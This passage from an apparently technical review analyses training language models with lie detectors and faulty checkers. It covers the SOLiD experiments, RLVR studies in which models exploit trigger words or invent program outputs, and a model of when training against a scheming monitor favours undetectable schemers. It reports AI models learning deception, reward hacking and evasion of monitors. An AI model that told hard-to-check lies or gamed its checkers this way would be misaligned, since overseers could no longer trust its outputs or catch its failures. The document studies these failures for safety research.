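| Average reward (truth = 1) | −0.85 | 1.85 | −0.31 |

The overall detection rate of 77% is more than twice the break-even rate, and the average lie earns much less than the truth. But a hard-to-check lie earns nearly twice as much as the truth. Cundy and Gleave note that the average reward indicates the best policy only for a model that can't fool the detector. A model that can tell hard-to-check lies can fool the detector, so the average reward doesn't indicate its best policy.

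How far training shifts towards these lies depends on the KL penalty. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a standard result about the policy that best balances reward against the penalty:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a)}{\pi^{*}(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Here *a* and *b* are two responses to the same prompt, with rewards *r*ₐ and *r*_b. The best policy starts from the reference model's odds between them and multiplies those odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap in reward. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 90% of the time, tells checkable lies 8% of the time and hard-to-check lies 2% of the time, and that the reward model gives each kind its average reward from the table. The best policy is then:

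| KL coefficient β | Truth | Checkable lies | Hard-to-check lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| 0.25 | 60.0% | under 0.1% | 40.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 99.1% |

With the strongest penalty, β = 1, the model lies 6% of the time, down from the reference model's 10%, but tells more than twice as many hard-to-check lies. As the penalty weakens, these lies come to make up most of its answers. Cundy and Gleave used a β of 0.1 by default, but the table describes an optimum that a real training run may not reach. The table also assumes that the reward model has learned to distinguish the two kinds of lie. If it treated all lies alike, it would score them about one point below the truth, and training would reduce both kinds.

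### Random misses and the index J

Under pass-as-honest labelling, a missed lie earns only as much reward as the truth. The closest large body of evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, an automatic checker, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so a wrong answer that passes earns as much as a right one. RLVR studies measure correctness rather than lying, and many of the wrong answers are presumably honest mistakes, but missed errors affect the reward in the same way as missed lies.

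Suppose the intended reward *r\** is 1 for an honest response and 0 for a lie. If detection errors depend on nothing else, honest responses earn 1 − *f* on average and lies earn 1 − *e*. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, express this relationship in a formula that becomes, in the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed reward} \mid r^{*}] = (1-e) + (e-f)\,r^{*}$$

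The constant 1 − *e* doesn't affect training with GRPO, because GRPO generates several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. This leaves the intended reward multiplied by *e* − *f*, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is called Youden's index, or *J* = TPR − FPR. *J* is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that flags responses at random, and about 0.84 for the monitor in the table based on OpenAI's figures. Papers on checkers usually count acceptance as the positive result, so their false positive is a missed lie here, but *J* is the same either way.

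This explains why purely random misses are fairly harmless when a missed lie earns no more than the truth. Every lie, whatever its subject or wording, has the same average reward, which is lower than the truth's as long as *J* is positive. The policy can't earn more by switching to a different kind of lie, so the misses weaken the incentive to be honest but don't reverse it. Under SOLiD's rewards, a missed lie earns more than the truth, so even random misses reverse the incentive once detection falls below the break-even rate.

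Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how learning proceeds under GRPO with random errors. In their simplest case, the share *p* of wrong answers changes over time according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^{2}(1-p)^{2}$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards, by which GRPO divides. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* sets the direction. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. According to this theory, noise with a positive *J* changes the rate of learning but not its final result. At *J* = 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

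Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, while randomly flipping the test results at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try before training. After training, it scored:

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
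| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at *J* = 0 is clear. The evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged is weaker, because none of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one when training ended after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues take no position on where longer runs would finish.

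### Random errors can also lower the final result

More computation may not make up for the noise. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using a checker that made random errors, and increased the number of responses per prompt. The gap in accuracy persisted, and the gains from extra computation shrank sharply.

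In other studies, the effect ranges from a negligible loss to a collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without flips. But a different model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may be due to their training settings, which included a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty.

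A KL penalty can leave a permanent gap in theory as well. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on *J*, however long training lasts. For a reference model that lies 10% of the time, rewards of 1 and −1, and a β of 1, the formula for the best policy gives a lie rate of 1.5% with perfect detection and 3.9% if the detector misses a random half of the lies. A developer who knows the error rates can correct the rewards to compensate.

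It isn't clear whether missed errors or false alarms do more damage. At the same *J*, Rad and colleagues' model did worse when the checker accepted wrong programs than when it rejected right ones, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that rejecting right answers hurt more.

### Misses the model can learn to trigger

All of this changes if the model can influence which errors the labelling process misses. *J* must then be calculated separately for each kind of response. Suppose a detector has a 10% false alarm rate and the detection rates from the two-kind example, and the developer uses its flags unchecked under pass-as-honest labelling. *J* is 0.67 overall, but for hard-to-check statements it is 5% minus 10%, or −0.05, so a hard-to-check lie earns slightly more reward than a hard-to-check truth.

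Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that knew the right answers but also made errors that the researchers chose. In some runs the errors were random. In others, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word, or any answer close enough to the right one. The results for two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, were:

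| Checker | Qwen: sums correct | OLMo: sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that moderate random noise delays training but has little effect on the final result. That description fits Qwen better than OLMo, which lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of the right answers. The exploitable errors did far more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, it soon accepted almost every response. Because the responses in a group then earned the same reward, GRPO had little to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving.

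The two trigger words had different effects because the models behaved differently when they used them. They mostly put "Certainly" in front of ordinary working, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. In one printed example, the model presents −33.054 as the result of running a program, when the correct answer is 79.637. Egashira and colleagues don't discuss this as lying, but a made-up program output is close to the hard-to-check lies above, which are claims about work nobody saw.

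Accuracy collapsed even though the checker never gave a wrong answer more reward than a right one. At the start, the models got only about a fifth of the sums right, so honest working usually earned nothing, while the trigger word earned full reward every time. This is less of a problem when the reward depends only on honesty, since a model doesn't need to solve a task to report truthfully that it failed. But if the reward also depends on apparent success, an undetected false claim of success can earn more than an admission of failure, much as the trigger word usually earned more than honest working.

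Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases to see which patterns are dangerous. The result depended on how often the model already used the phrase and whether responses containing it tended to be right. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare phrases usually faded away. The faulty rule had no effect on an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python." A detector's blind spot is therefore most dangerous when it covers lies the model already tells.

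A checker's overall error rate predicts these outcomes poorly. One comparison used two checkers. The first accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and the second accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but produced worse models, apparently because it trained them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

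Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their survey, including with checkers whose errors weren't deliberately introduced. In one study, a language model judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. By contrast, a set of software tests that missed some wrong programs inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrong programs it accepted didn't grow. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

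An error may also be easier to exploit if it works on many prompts. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on single-digit multiplication, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer for each of 64 problems. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. In the idealised KL optimum, this makes no difference, because equally rewarded responses keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. In actual training, the wrong answer's share of accepted responses, initially about 13%, fell to 2.5% when it worked on one problem but averaged 16% when it worked on all of them. The 16% average was uncertain and included one collapsed run, but the upward trend held at nearly every setting they tried. They attribute the trend to the problems sharing one set of parameters, so training on a problem where the checker accepts the answer makes it more likely on other problems, and training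 on one where the checker rejects it makes it less likely. By the same logic, a stock denial that the detector misses in many conversations is probably a greater risk than an ingenious lie that it misses in only one.

### How often a trusted check is needed

A developer can't rely on rising rewards to show that honesty training is working. Suppose the share of responses that pass rises from 60% to 90% during training, while the share of passing responses that are lies rises from 10% to 45%. The average reward has gone up by half, but honest passing responses have fallen from 54% of the total to 49.5%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the general condition for this, which is that the shift towards accepted errors outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. They also prove that the complete training record, including every response, reward and parameter update,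 can't be used to tell whether accepted errors exist, because it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Finding the errors requires some outside information about which accepted responses are wrong.

Egashira and colleagues tested how much outside information is enough by replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. When the faulty checker had caused a plateau, using the perfect one on every tenth step mostly restored normal progress. When it had caused a collapse, using the perfect one on every tenth step only slowed the decline, and they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. In a separate experiment, they made the "python" rule apply only some of the time. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50%, the models stopped exploiting the rule.

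Even with frequent perfect checks, most models kept using the trigger word. They learned to combine it with correct working, which satisfied both checkers. A model trained with occasional trusted checks might similarly keep making claims that reviewers can't easily verify, but make them truthfully.

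## What happened when models were trained with lie detectors

Although SOLiD's rewards favour undetected lies, several of Cundy and Gleave's runs ended with a mostly honest model. The outcome depended on the detection rate, the training algorithm, the KL penalty and the reward model. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested whether model size also affects the outcome.

### Two algorithms trained on the same labels

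Cundy and Gleave mostly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to be fairly honest. They varied the probe's detection rate from about 35% to almost 100% by moving its threshold, and relabelled the data for each setting. They trained policies on these labels with GRPO and with DPO. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which of the policies' answers to new prompts were deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels on 91 of 100 responses. On review, the researchers decided that three of the nine disagreements were their own mistakes.

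GRPO produced either mostly honest or mostly dishonest models, with a steep change in between. When the detection rate was below roughly 70 to 75%, more than 85% of responses were lies. Above about 80%, fewer than 25% were. Under DPO, lying increased gradually as detection got worse, and it stayed below 25% at the detection rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study, adds that DPO policies never lied in more than 65% of responses and on average lied half as often as GRPO policies. Cundy and Gleave looked at three policies more closely, using 100 prompts for each:

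| Llama 8B model | Detection rate in labelling | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 22% |
| After GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| After GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| After DPO | 82% | 15% |

At a 57% detection rate, GRPO made the model about four times as deceptive as it was at the start. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) describes this as the main risk of the approach, because the developer ends up with a model that still lies and has learned to evade the detector. The incentive to lie existed even without the probe, since the simulated cheap labeller would have preferred the lie in 73% of pairs.

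The 93% figure is surprising because most of the labels favoured honesty. With 57% detection and SOLiD's rewards, the truthful response wins about 62% of comparisons, so a model that learned only which kind of response usually wins would have told the truth.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the result to exploration. GRPO generates eight responses to each prompt and the reward model scores all of them, so the policy gets direct feedback on which of its own lies score higher than the truth. DPO has only one prewritten truthful response and one prewritten lie for each prompt, and when the lie is preferred, it's hard to work out which of its features was responsible. DPO can still learn how often lies are preferred overall. A policy that lied at exactly that rate would lie 12% of the time with perfect detection and 73% of the time with none, and the DPO results were much closer to this rate than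 the GRPO results were.

(The paper starts the line at 5% instead of 12%, repeating its misprint for the chance that a caught lie beats the truth. The formula does give 5% for a caught lie against a missed one, which may be where the number came from.)

Both algorithms had the same prompts and labels, so the difference must come from the algorithms. Exploration may not be the whole explanation, because GRPO also uses a separate reward model and DPO doesn't. Running DPO on freshly generated responses would help to separate the effect of exploration from that of the reward model. On-policy methods usually produce somewhat better models, so a developer who chose DPO would probably give up some quality, but the experiments can't show how much.

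### The KL penalty

In these experiments, the KL penalty, which developers often think of as a way to keep a model's writing from degenerating, also reduced deception in some models. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that with a detection rate of about 68%, raising the coefficient β from 0 to 0.5 lowered GRPO's deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and the wording became very repetitive. With a detection rate of about 91%, β made much less difference. DPO policies trained at a similar detection rate lied in fewer than 10% of responses at every β that Cundy and Gleave tried.

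β matters so much because the best policy under a KL penalty depends on it exponentially. If the reward model scores a lie one point higher than the truth, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of telling the lie by e^(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, the study's default. An honest reference model therefore still has a lot of influence at 0.5 but almost none at 0.1, although a real training run may stop well before reaching the best policy.

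Cundy and Gleave were surprised that their reference models were fairly honest. They had trained these models to imitate the preferred responses, many of which were lies when detection was poor, but the models' lying increased little if at all as detection got worse. They suggest that one pass through such noisy data wasn't enough for the models to learn the pattern. The KL penalty was therefore holding the policy close to a model that was more honest than the responses it had been trained on. Some developers may not have this protection, because Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β, the weight on the KL penalty.

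### Why a better reward model led to more lying

The preference labels affect the GRPO policy only through the reward model, so the result depends on whether the reward model can distinguish missed lies from caught ones.

The standard reward model has to infer which lies the probe catches from which response won each comparison. These results are noisy, because a missed lie loses to the truth 27% of the time and a caught lie sometimes wins. Cundy and Gleave's stronger version is trained directly on the assigned rewards, which correctly record whether the probe caught each lie. It estimates the probability of each possible reward and outputs the average. With unlimited data the two versions would be the same, so the stronger one shows roughly what a more capable reward model would do.

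With the stronger reward model, GRPO policies needed a higher detection rate to become honest. Cundy and Gleave report in an appendix that the threshold was about 60% with the standard reward model and about 75% with the stronger one. The 60% doesn't fit well with the 70 to 75% they give for the standard model elsewhere in the paper. The change to honesty is steep and the results are noisy, so the threshold is probably uncertain by ten percentage points or more.

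A better reward model can have this effect because it can distinguish between lies. If a reward model estimates a probability *q* that the probe missed a particular lie, the average-reward formula gives that lie a predicted reward of 3*q* − 1, which is higher than the truth's reward of 1 only if *q* is above two thirds. A reward model that can't distinguish between lies gives them all the same *q*, the overall share of lies that the probe misses. With 60% detection, *q* is 40% and every lie scores lower than the truth. The better model gives some lies a *q* near 100%, and GRPO's exploration can find those lies and make them more common.

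With better detection, the model has fewer missed lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 lies in the training data, a probe that catches 57% misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900.

The stronger reward model identified about 55% of the lies that the detector missed when the detection rate was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Over the same range, the share of the policy's responses that were lies fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest change in the reward model could explain a drop this large.

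However, Cundy and Gleave's comparison leaves out the number of missed lies, which also changes. At 70% detection, 30% of lies are missed and the reward model recognises 55% of those, so about 17% of all lies score clearly above the truth. At 88% detection, that share is 35% of 12%, or about 4%. The share of lies that the policy could gain from telling therefore falls by a factor of about four, which is close to the drop in lying. This makes the explanation more plausible than they suggest, although it doesn't prove that the reward model was responsible, and the calculation leaves out any caught lies that the reward model mistook for missed ones.

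### Why the tipping point was so far above one third

Lying stops increasing average reward once the detector catches one third of lies, or about 38% with preference labels, but GRPO policies became honest only when it caught somewhere between 60% and 75%. The obvious explanation is that some lies are much harder to catch than others and the policy learned to tell the harder ones.

The stronger reward model's predictions help test whether a lie's content affected its chance of being caught. If every lie had the same 60% chance, the best prediction for each would be 3 × 0.4 − 1, or 0.2. That is more than half a point from both −1, the reward for a caught lie, and 2, the reward for a missed one, so by Cundy and Gleave's measure a well-fitted reward model would have got no lies right. The stronger model got most of both kinds right. Memorising its training data could have helped, and the paper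 doesn't specify whether the test used new responses.

The policies' behaviour on new prompts supports the same conclusion. Almost all the lies told by the policy trained at 57% detection scored below the probe's threshold. If the policy had been telling lies at random, the probe should have caught more than half of them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive responses, and found that detection rates can vary widely. Most of the lies were written under an added instruction to deceive, but some were spontaneous. The probe separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8B model and 2% of those from the 70B model. The overall detection rate barely reflected these misses because spontaneous lies made up only 9% of the 8B model's test lies and 4% of the 70B model's. Under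 SOLiD's rewards, the 8B model would earn an average of about 1.7 points for a spontaneous lie and the 70B model about 1.9, compared with 1 for the truth.

These lies are weaker evidence than they look from the numbers, because an AI judge labelled them as lies and some were borderline. Several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. They also came from models that hadn't yet been trained with SOLiD, so they don't show which lies the trained policies would tell.

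Differences between lies can explain why the tipping point was above one third, but not why policies became honest at 90% detection even though the probe still missed some lies and those lies earned more than the truth. The most likely reason is that the reward model had too few examples to learn what the missed lies had in common, while the KL penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from an honest reference model. If so, the honesty could disappear with more data, a better reward model or a weaker penalty, even with the same detector.

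### Does it work on larger models?

Cundy and Gleave also trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. All three sizes became mostly honest when the detection rate was above 90%, but the results were too noisy to show a trend with size. Larger models could end up more honest because probes work better on them, with AUC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. But larger reward models should also need fewer missed lies to learn what the probe misses, which could make the trained models less honest.

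Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the procedure on five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 600 million to 32 billion. They used CISPO, a variant of GRPO. Models of different sizes drift by different amounts under the same β, so the researchers adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. When they repeated the Llama runs with a fixed β, deception rates were very similar.

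The main measure, undetected deception, is the share of all responses that are lies a probe with a fixed threshold doesn't flag. When labelling had a 99% detection rate, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. Detected lies were fairly rare at high detection rates, so the drop wasn't simply due to larger models telling lies that were easier to catch.

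The trend is convincing only at high detection rates. For Llama, it was clear at detection rates of 80% and above. At lower rates, it was only marginally significant and depended on the 405B model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues could afford to train only once per setting. Qwen showed no significant trend at 70% or below. Despite its size, a 70B model trained on its own responses with a 60% detection rate lied in response to 78% of test prompts. An 8B model trained the same way with 64% detection lied in response to 84%.

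Larger models were also more honest to begin with. Before this training, the judge rated about 80% of the smallest models' answers as deceptive, but fewer than 20% of the largest models'. Small models often invent details, so some of this apparent deception is probably incompetence. Finishing at 34% is a big improvement for a 1B model, but 14% may be only slightly better than where the 405B model started, especially as that figure leaves out any lies that the probe detected.

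### The reward model and the reference model

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the proposed explanation that better detection weakens the reward model's preference for missed lies, which in turn makes the policy lie less. They measured that preference as the chance that the reward model would score a random missed lie above a random honest response. The reward model has no preference at 50%, and it pushes the policy towards lying at higher values.

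As predicted, reward models had a weaker preference for missed lies when detection was better, and policies whose reward models had a weaker preference told fewer undetected lies. The correlation between the strength of this preference and how often policies told undetected lies ranged from 0.73 to 0.94 across the Qwen models and from 0.52 to 0.87 across the Llama models.

Larger reward models preferred missed lies more strongly than smaller ones did when the detection rate was 80% or below, but there was no significant trend at higher rates. The results therefore didn't support the worry that a large reward model would learn to exploit even a few missed lies, at least for this dataset and models of up to 405 billion parameters.

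At the lower detection rates, larger policies didn't lie more, even though larger reward models pushed harder towards lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to the reference model as the explanation. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model and the KL penalty keeps it close, so a more deceptive reference model should produce a more deceptive policy, regardless of the reward model. Larger reference models lied less, which offset the effect of the larger reward models.

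*Training AI Models on Detected Lies Only* used a regression to separate two influences on each policy's undetected deception: the reward model's preference and the reference model's own undetected deception. Across 14 groups of experiments, a higher value of either one went with more deception. In 12 groups, the two effects were statistically indistinguishable in size, but some groups were very small, so this is weak evidence that the effects were equal. The regression also can't rule out a common cause, such as model size, that influences both predictors and the policy.

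Missed lies can therefore do damage twice. They teach the reward model to prefer lies, and they are among the preferred responses that the reference model learns to imitate. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results for an 8B Llama model at 70% detection show both stages, as rated by two versions of the judge:

| Stage of training | Lies, according to the 2025 judge | Lies, according to the stricter 2026 judge |
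|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Reference model | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Final policy | 57.5% | 74.0% |

Learning to imitate the preferred responses accounts for more than a third of the total increase in lying, whichever judge is used. This conflicts with Cundy and Gleave's finding that their reference models barely changed. The choice of judge can't explain the conflict, because the increase here is also large with the 2025 judge. Imitation training may therefore not preserve a model's honesty, and a developer who wants an honest reference model can check how often it lies before starting reinforcement learning.

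### How reliable are the numbers?

The table also suggests that the 2025 study undercounted lies. Its judge had to label every response truthful or deceptive, and it tended to accept misleading answers that weren't outright false. The 2026 judge had stricter instructions and could also answer "ambiguous". The two judges disagreed on 33 of the final policy's 200 responses. A human annotator who couldn't see either verdict agreed with the 2026 judge on 28 of them. The 91% agreement that Cundy and Gleave reported is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the remaining errors were probably concentrated in responses from the trained models, whose honesty they wanted to measure.

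Even with the 2025 judge, the newer policy lied in 57.5% of responses at 70% detection, whereas the original study found lying rates above 85% at similar detection rates. Across all detection rates, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a more gradual change from lying to honesty. They think this is mainly because the KL penalty was controlled differently and the reward model was trained on two passes through the data instead of four. Less training would give the reward model less chance to learn which lies the probe misses. A developer therefore can't treat 70% or 75% as a general safety threshold. Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%, and even at 99% the smallest Llama model told undetected lies in a third of its responses.

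### How far the results apply

The simulated cheap labeller prefers every missed lie to the truth by the same margin. A real reviewer would find some lies more convincing than others and would sometimes prefer an honest answer to a lie they had missed, so the break-even rate would vary between kinds of lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest using small language models as the cheap labellers, which would make the mistakes less artificial.

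Each pair in DolusChat sets a truthful response against a lie, but most pairs in ordinary preference data would probably differ in other ways, such as clarity or tone. The reward model would then learn from fewer lies that the detector missed, which should help honesty, but also from fewer that it caught, which should hurt it. Neither study shows which effect would be larger.

The lies are unusually easy to verify because each one contradicts information in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a monitor that reads the text would do better than a probe in this setting. The results provide little evidence about lies that depend on information the monitor doesn't have, such as false claims about work that nobody observed. A detector would be most useful for catching such lies, but it would probably miss them most often.

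Neither study included reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A monitor could read that reasoning as well as the activations, but a lie may be harder to find in a long text. Many developers also train these models with RLVR rather than preference labels, and SOLiD may behave differently there. The KL target of 0.15 may be tighter than in the most aggressive reinforcement learning, but it is twice the 0.075 reported for the final training run of Olmo 3, an openly documented model.

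Undetected deception was about as low when the probe was trained on a different dataset, at least for larger models and high detection rates, though false alarms became much more common. It was also similar with SOLiD-Defer, which skips the trusted reviews.

Other researchers have trained models directly against a monitor's score, rather than using the score only for labelling, and have also found that models can learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

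## How detection rates change as the model learns

In honesty training, the model being trained writes the responses that the detector checks. Training changes which lies there are to catch, so a detection rate measured beforehand may be badly wrong afterwards. Most research on missing labels assumes a population that stays the same whatever the labelling process catches. For example, when doctors miss a disease, the patient's record is incomplete, but the patient doesn't develop a different disease as a result.

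### The same detector with a different mix of lies

For a policy π, the average detection rate is

$$\bar{e}(\pi) = \sum_k w_k(\pi)\, e_k$$

where *e*ₖ is the chance of catching a lie of kind *k* and *w*ₖ(π) is that kind's share of the policy's lies. The detector sets *e*ₖ, but the policy sets *w*ₖ.

In the earlier example, the detector caught 95% of checkable lies and 5% of hard-to-check ones, so it caught 77% of all lies when 80% of them were checkable. If training reduces the checkable share to 10%, the detection rate falls to 14%, even though the detector still gives each response the same verdict. Under SOLiD's rewards, the average reward for a lie would rise from −0.31 to 1.58, compared with 1 for the truth.

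The best policies under a KL penalty, worked out earlier for the same example, show how far the mix might move:

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that are lies | 10% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
| Share of lies that are hard to check | 20% | 79% | 98% |
| Average detection rate | 77% | 24% | 7% |
| Responses that are caught lies | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Responses that are missed lies | 2.3% | 4.7% | 10.3% |

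At β = 1, caught lies fall by about 80% while missed lies double. A developer who still assumed a 77% detection rate would estimate that 1.9% of responses were lies, when the true figure is 6.2%. At β = 0.5, caught lies fall by 90%, but the model lies slightly more often than it did at the start.

The chance of catching a given kind of lie can change too, because training alters the activations that a probe reads. To avoid this, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the trained policy's responses through the original model, so that the probe read the kind of activations it was trained on. As a check, they also trained a new probe on the policy's own activations. The share of undetected lies stayed the same, within the variation between runs, so an outdated probe didn't explain the missed lies in that experiment.

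### Do checkers get worse as models improve?

The clearest measurements concern wrong answers rather than lies. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered the same problems and then judged one another's answers without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

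Stronger models' mistakes could be harder to detect simply because they occur on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues partly controlled for this by using only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, and they found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how often judges rejected wrong answers to it. Their explanation is that weak models contradict themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. GPT-4o's advantage as a judge over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models being judged got stronger, so the better judge helped least where mistakes were hardest to detect.

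This comparison is between different models, not between stages of one model's training. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of outputs. Their survey does include a few measurements made during training:

| Checker | Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority answer | Rewards that were correct | About 80% to 48% in 260 steps |
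| Weak AI judge using medical marking criteria | Newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly | 39% to 65% |
| Software tests with gaps | Wrong programs accepted | No growth in 800 steps |

The first row, from He and colleagues, is an extreme case because the model being trained is also the checker. It answers each question several times, and training rewards agreement with the most common answer. The reward kept rising while the model's accuracy collapsed. In the second row, Mahmoud and colleagues saw no such trend with a stronger judge. Together with Zhang's result in the third row, this suggests that drift isn't inevitable. Gupta and Joshi call drift only a hypothesis for checkers that have a reference answer.

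The closest measurement for lies comes from SOLiD. A probe detected 57% of the lies in the training data but almost none of those told by the resulting GRPO policy.

Developers can update a detector as they find its blind spots. In a study by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi summarise, retraining an AI judge on inputs that had fooled it cut its wrong acceptances during later training from an average of 655 to 42, and prevented the collapses seen without the retraining. But a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

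### Selection between whole models

This reasoning applies to models as well as responses. A training run could produce many different models, depending on its random starting point and data, and penalising detected deception changes which of them is likely to result.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works this out for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. It divides the possible models into three types: aligned models (A), schemers that a monitor catches at least some of the time (D, for detectable), and schemers that evade it (U, for undetectable). Suppose their probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If training removes every detectable schemer and has no other effect, the chance of getting an undetectable one becomes

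$$P(U \mid \text{training}) = \frac{P(U)}{P(A)+P(U)} = \frac{0.1}{0.3+0.1} = 0.25$$

The chance of an aligned model also rises, from 0.3 to 0.75. Training makes both outcomes 2.5 times as likely because they split the probability previously assigned to detectable schemers.

The post then allows for the possibility that training favours one of the two remaining types. Its *generalisation coefficient*, R, is the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training, divided by the same ratio without training. That ratio starts at 3 in the example and becomes 3R, so

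$$P(U \mid \text{training}) = \frac{P(U)}{R\,P(A)+P(U)}$$

Undetectable schemers become no more likely if the denominator is at least 1. Since the three starting probabilities add up to 1, this requires R·P(A) + P(U) ≥ P(A) + P(D) + P(U), which simplifies to

$$R \geq 1 + \frac{P(D)}{P(A)}$$

With the example's numbers, R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

In the post's hypothetical example, a developer runs a monitor on several saved versions of a model, such as failed release candidates, and finds that about 60% of them scheme detectably. The developer assumes that at most 10% are undetectable schemers, which leaves at least 30% aligned. These figures are illustrative.

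The more of the candidate models the monitor catches, the more cautious the developer should be about training on the results. If only 10% were detectable schemers and 80% were aligned, an R of 1.125 would be enough. The post calls this counterintuitive, since more examples of bad behaviour should make it clearer what the developer wants. But they also reveal more about which failures the monitor can detect. The concern depends on how many different models the monitor catches, so a large batch of examples from a single model is less worrying.

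### How demanding the condition is

Another way to read the inequality is to ask what happens to the detectable schemers. Suppose training makes some of them undetectable and the rest aligned, and leaves the other two types alone:

| Detectable schemers that become undetectable | Aligned models afterwards | Undetectable schemers afterwards | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 3 |
| 10% | 84% | 16% | 1.75 |
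| 25% | 75% | 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 0.14 |

R reaches 3 only if every detectable schemer becomes aligned. To exceed 3, training would also have to align some schemers that the monitor never catches. This standard is very strict because it rules out any increase in undetectable schemers, even if many more models end up aligned.

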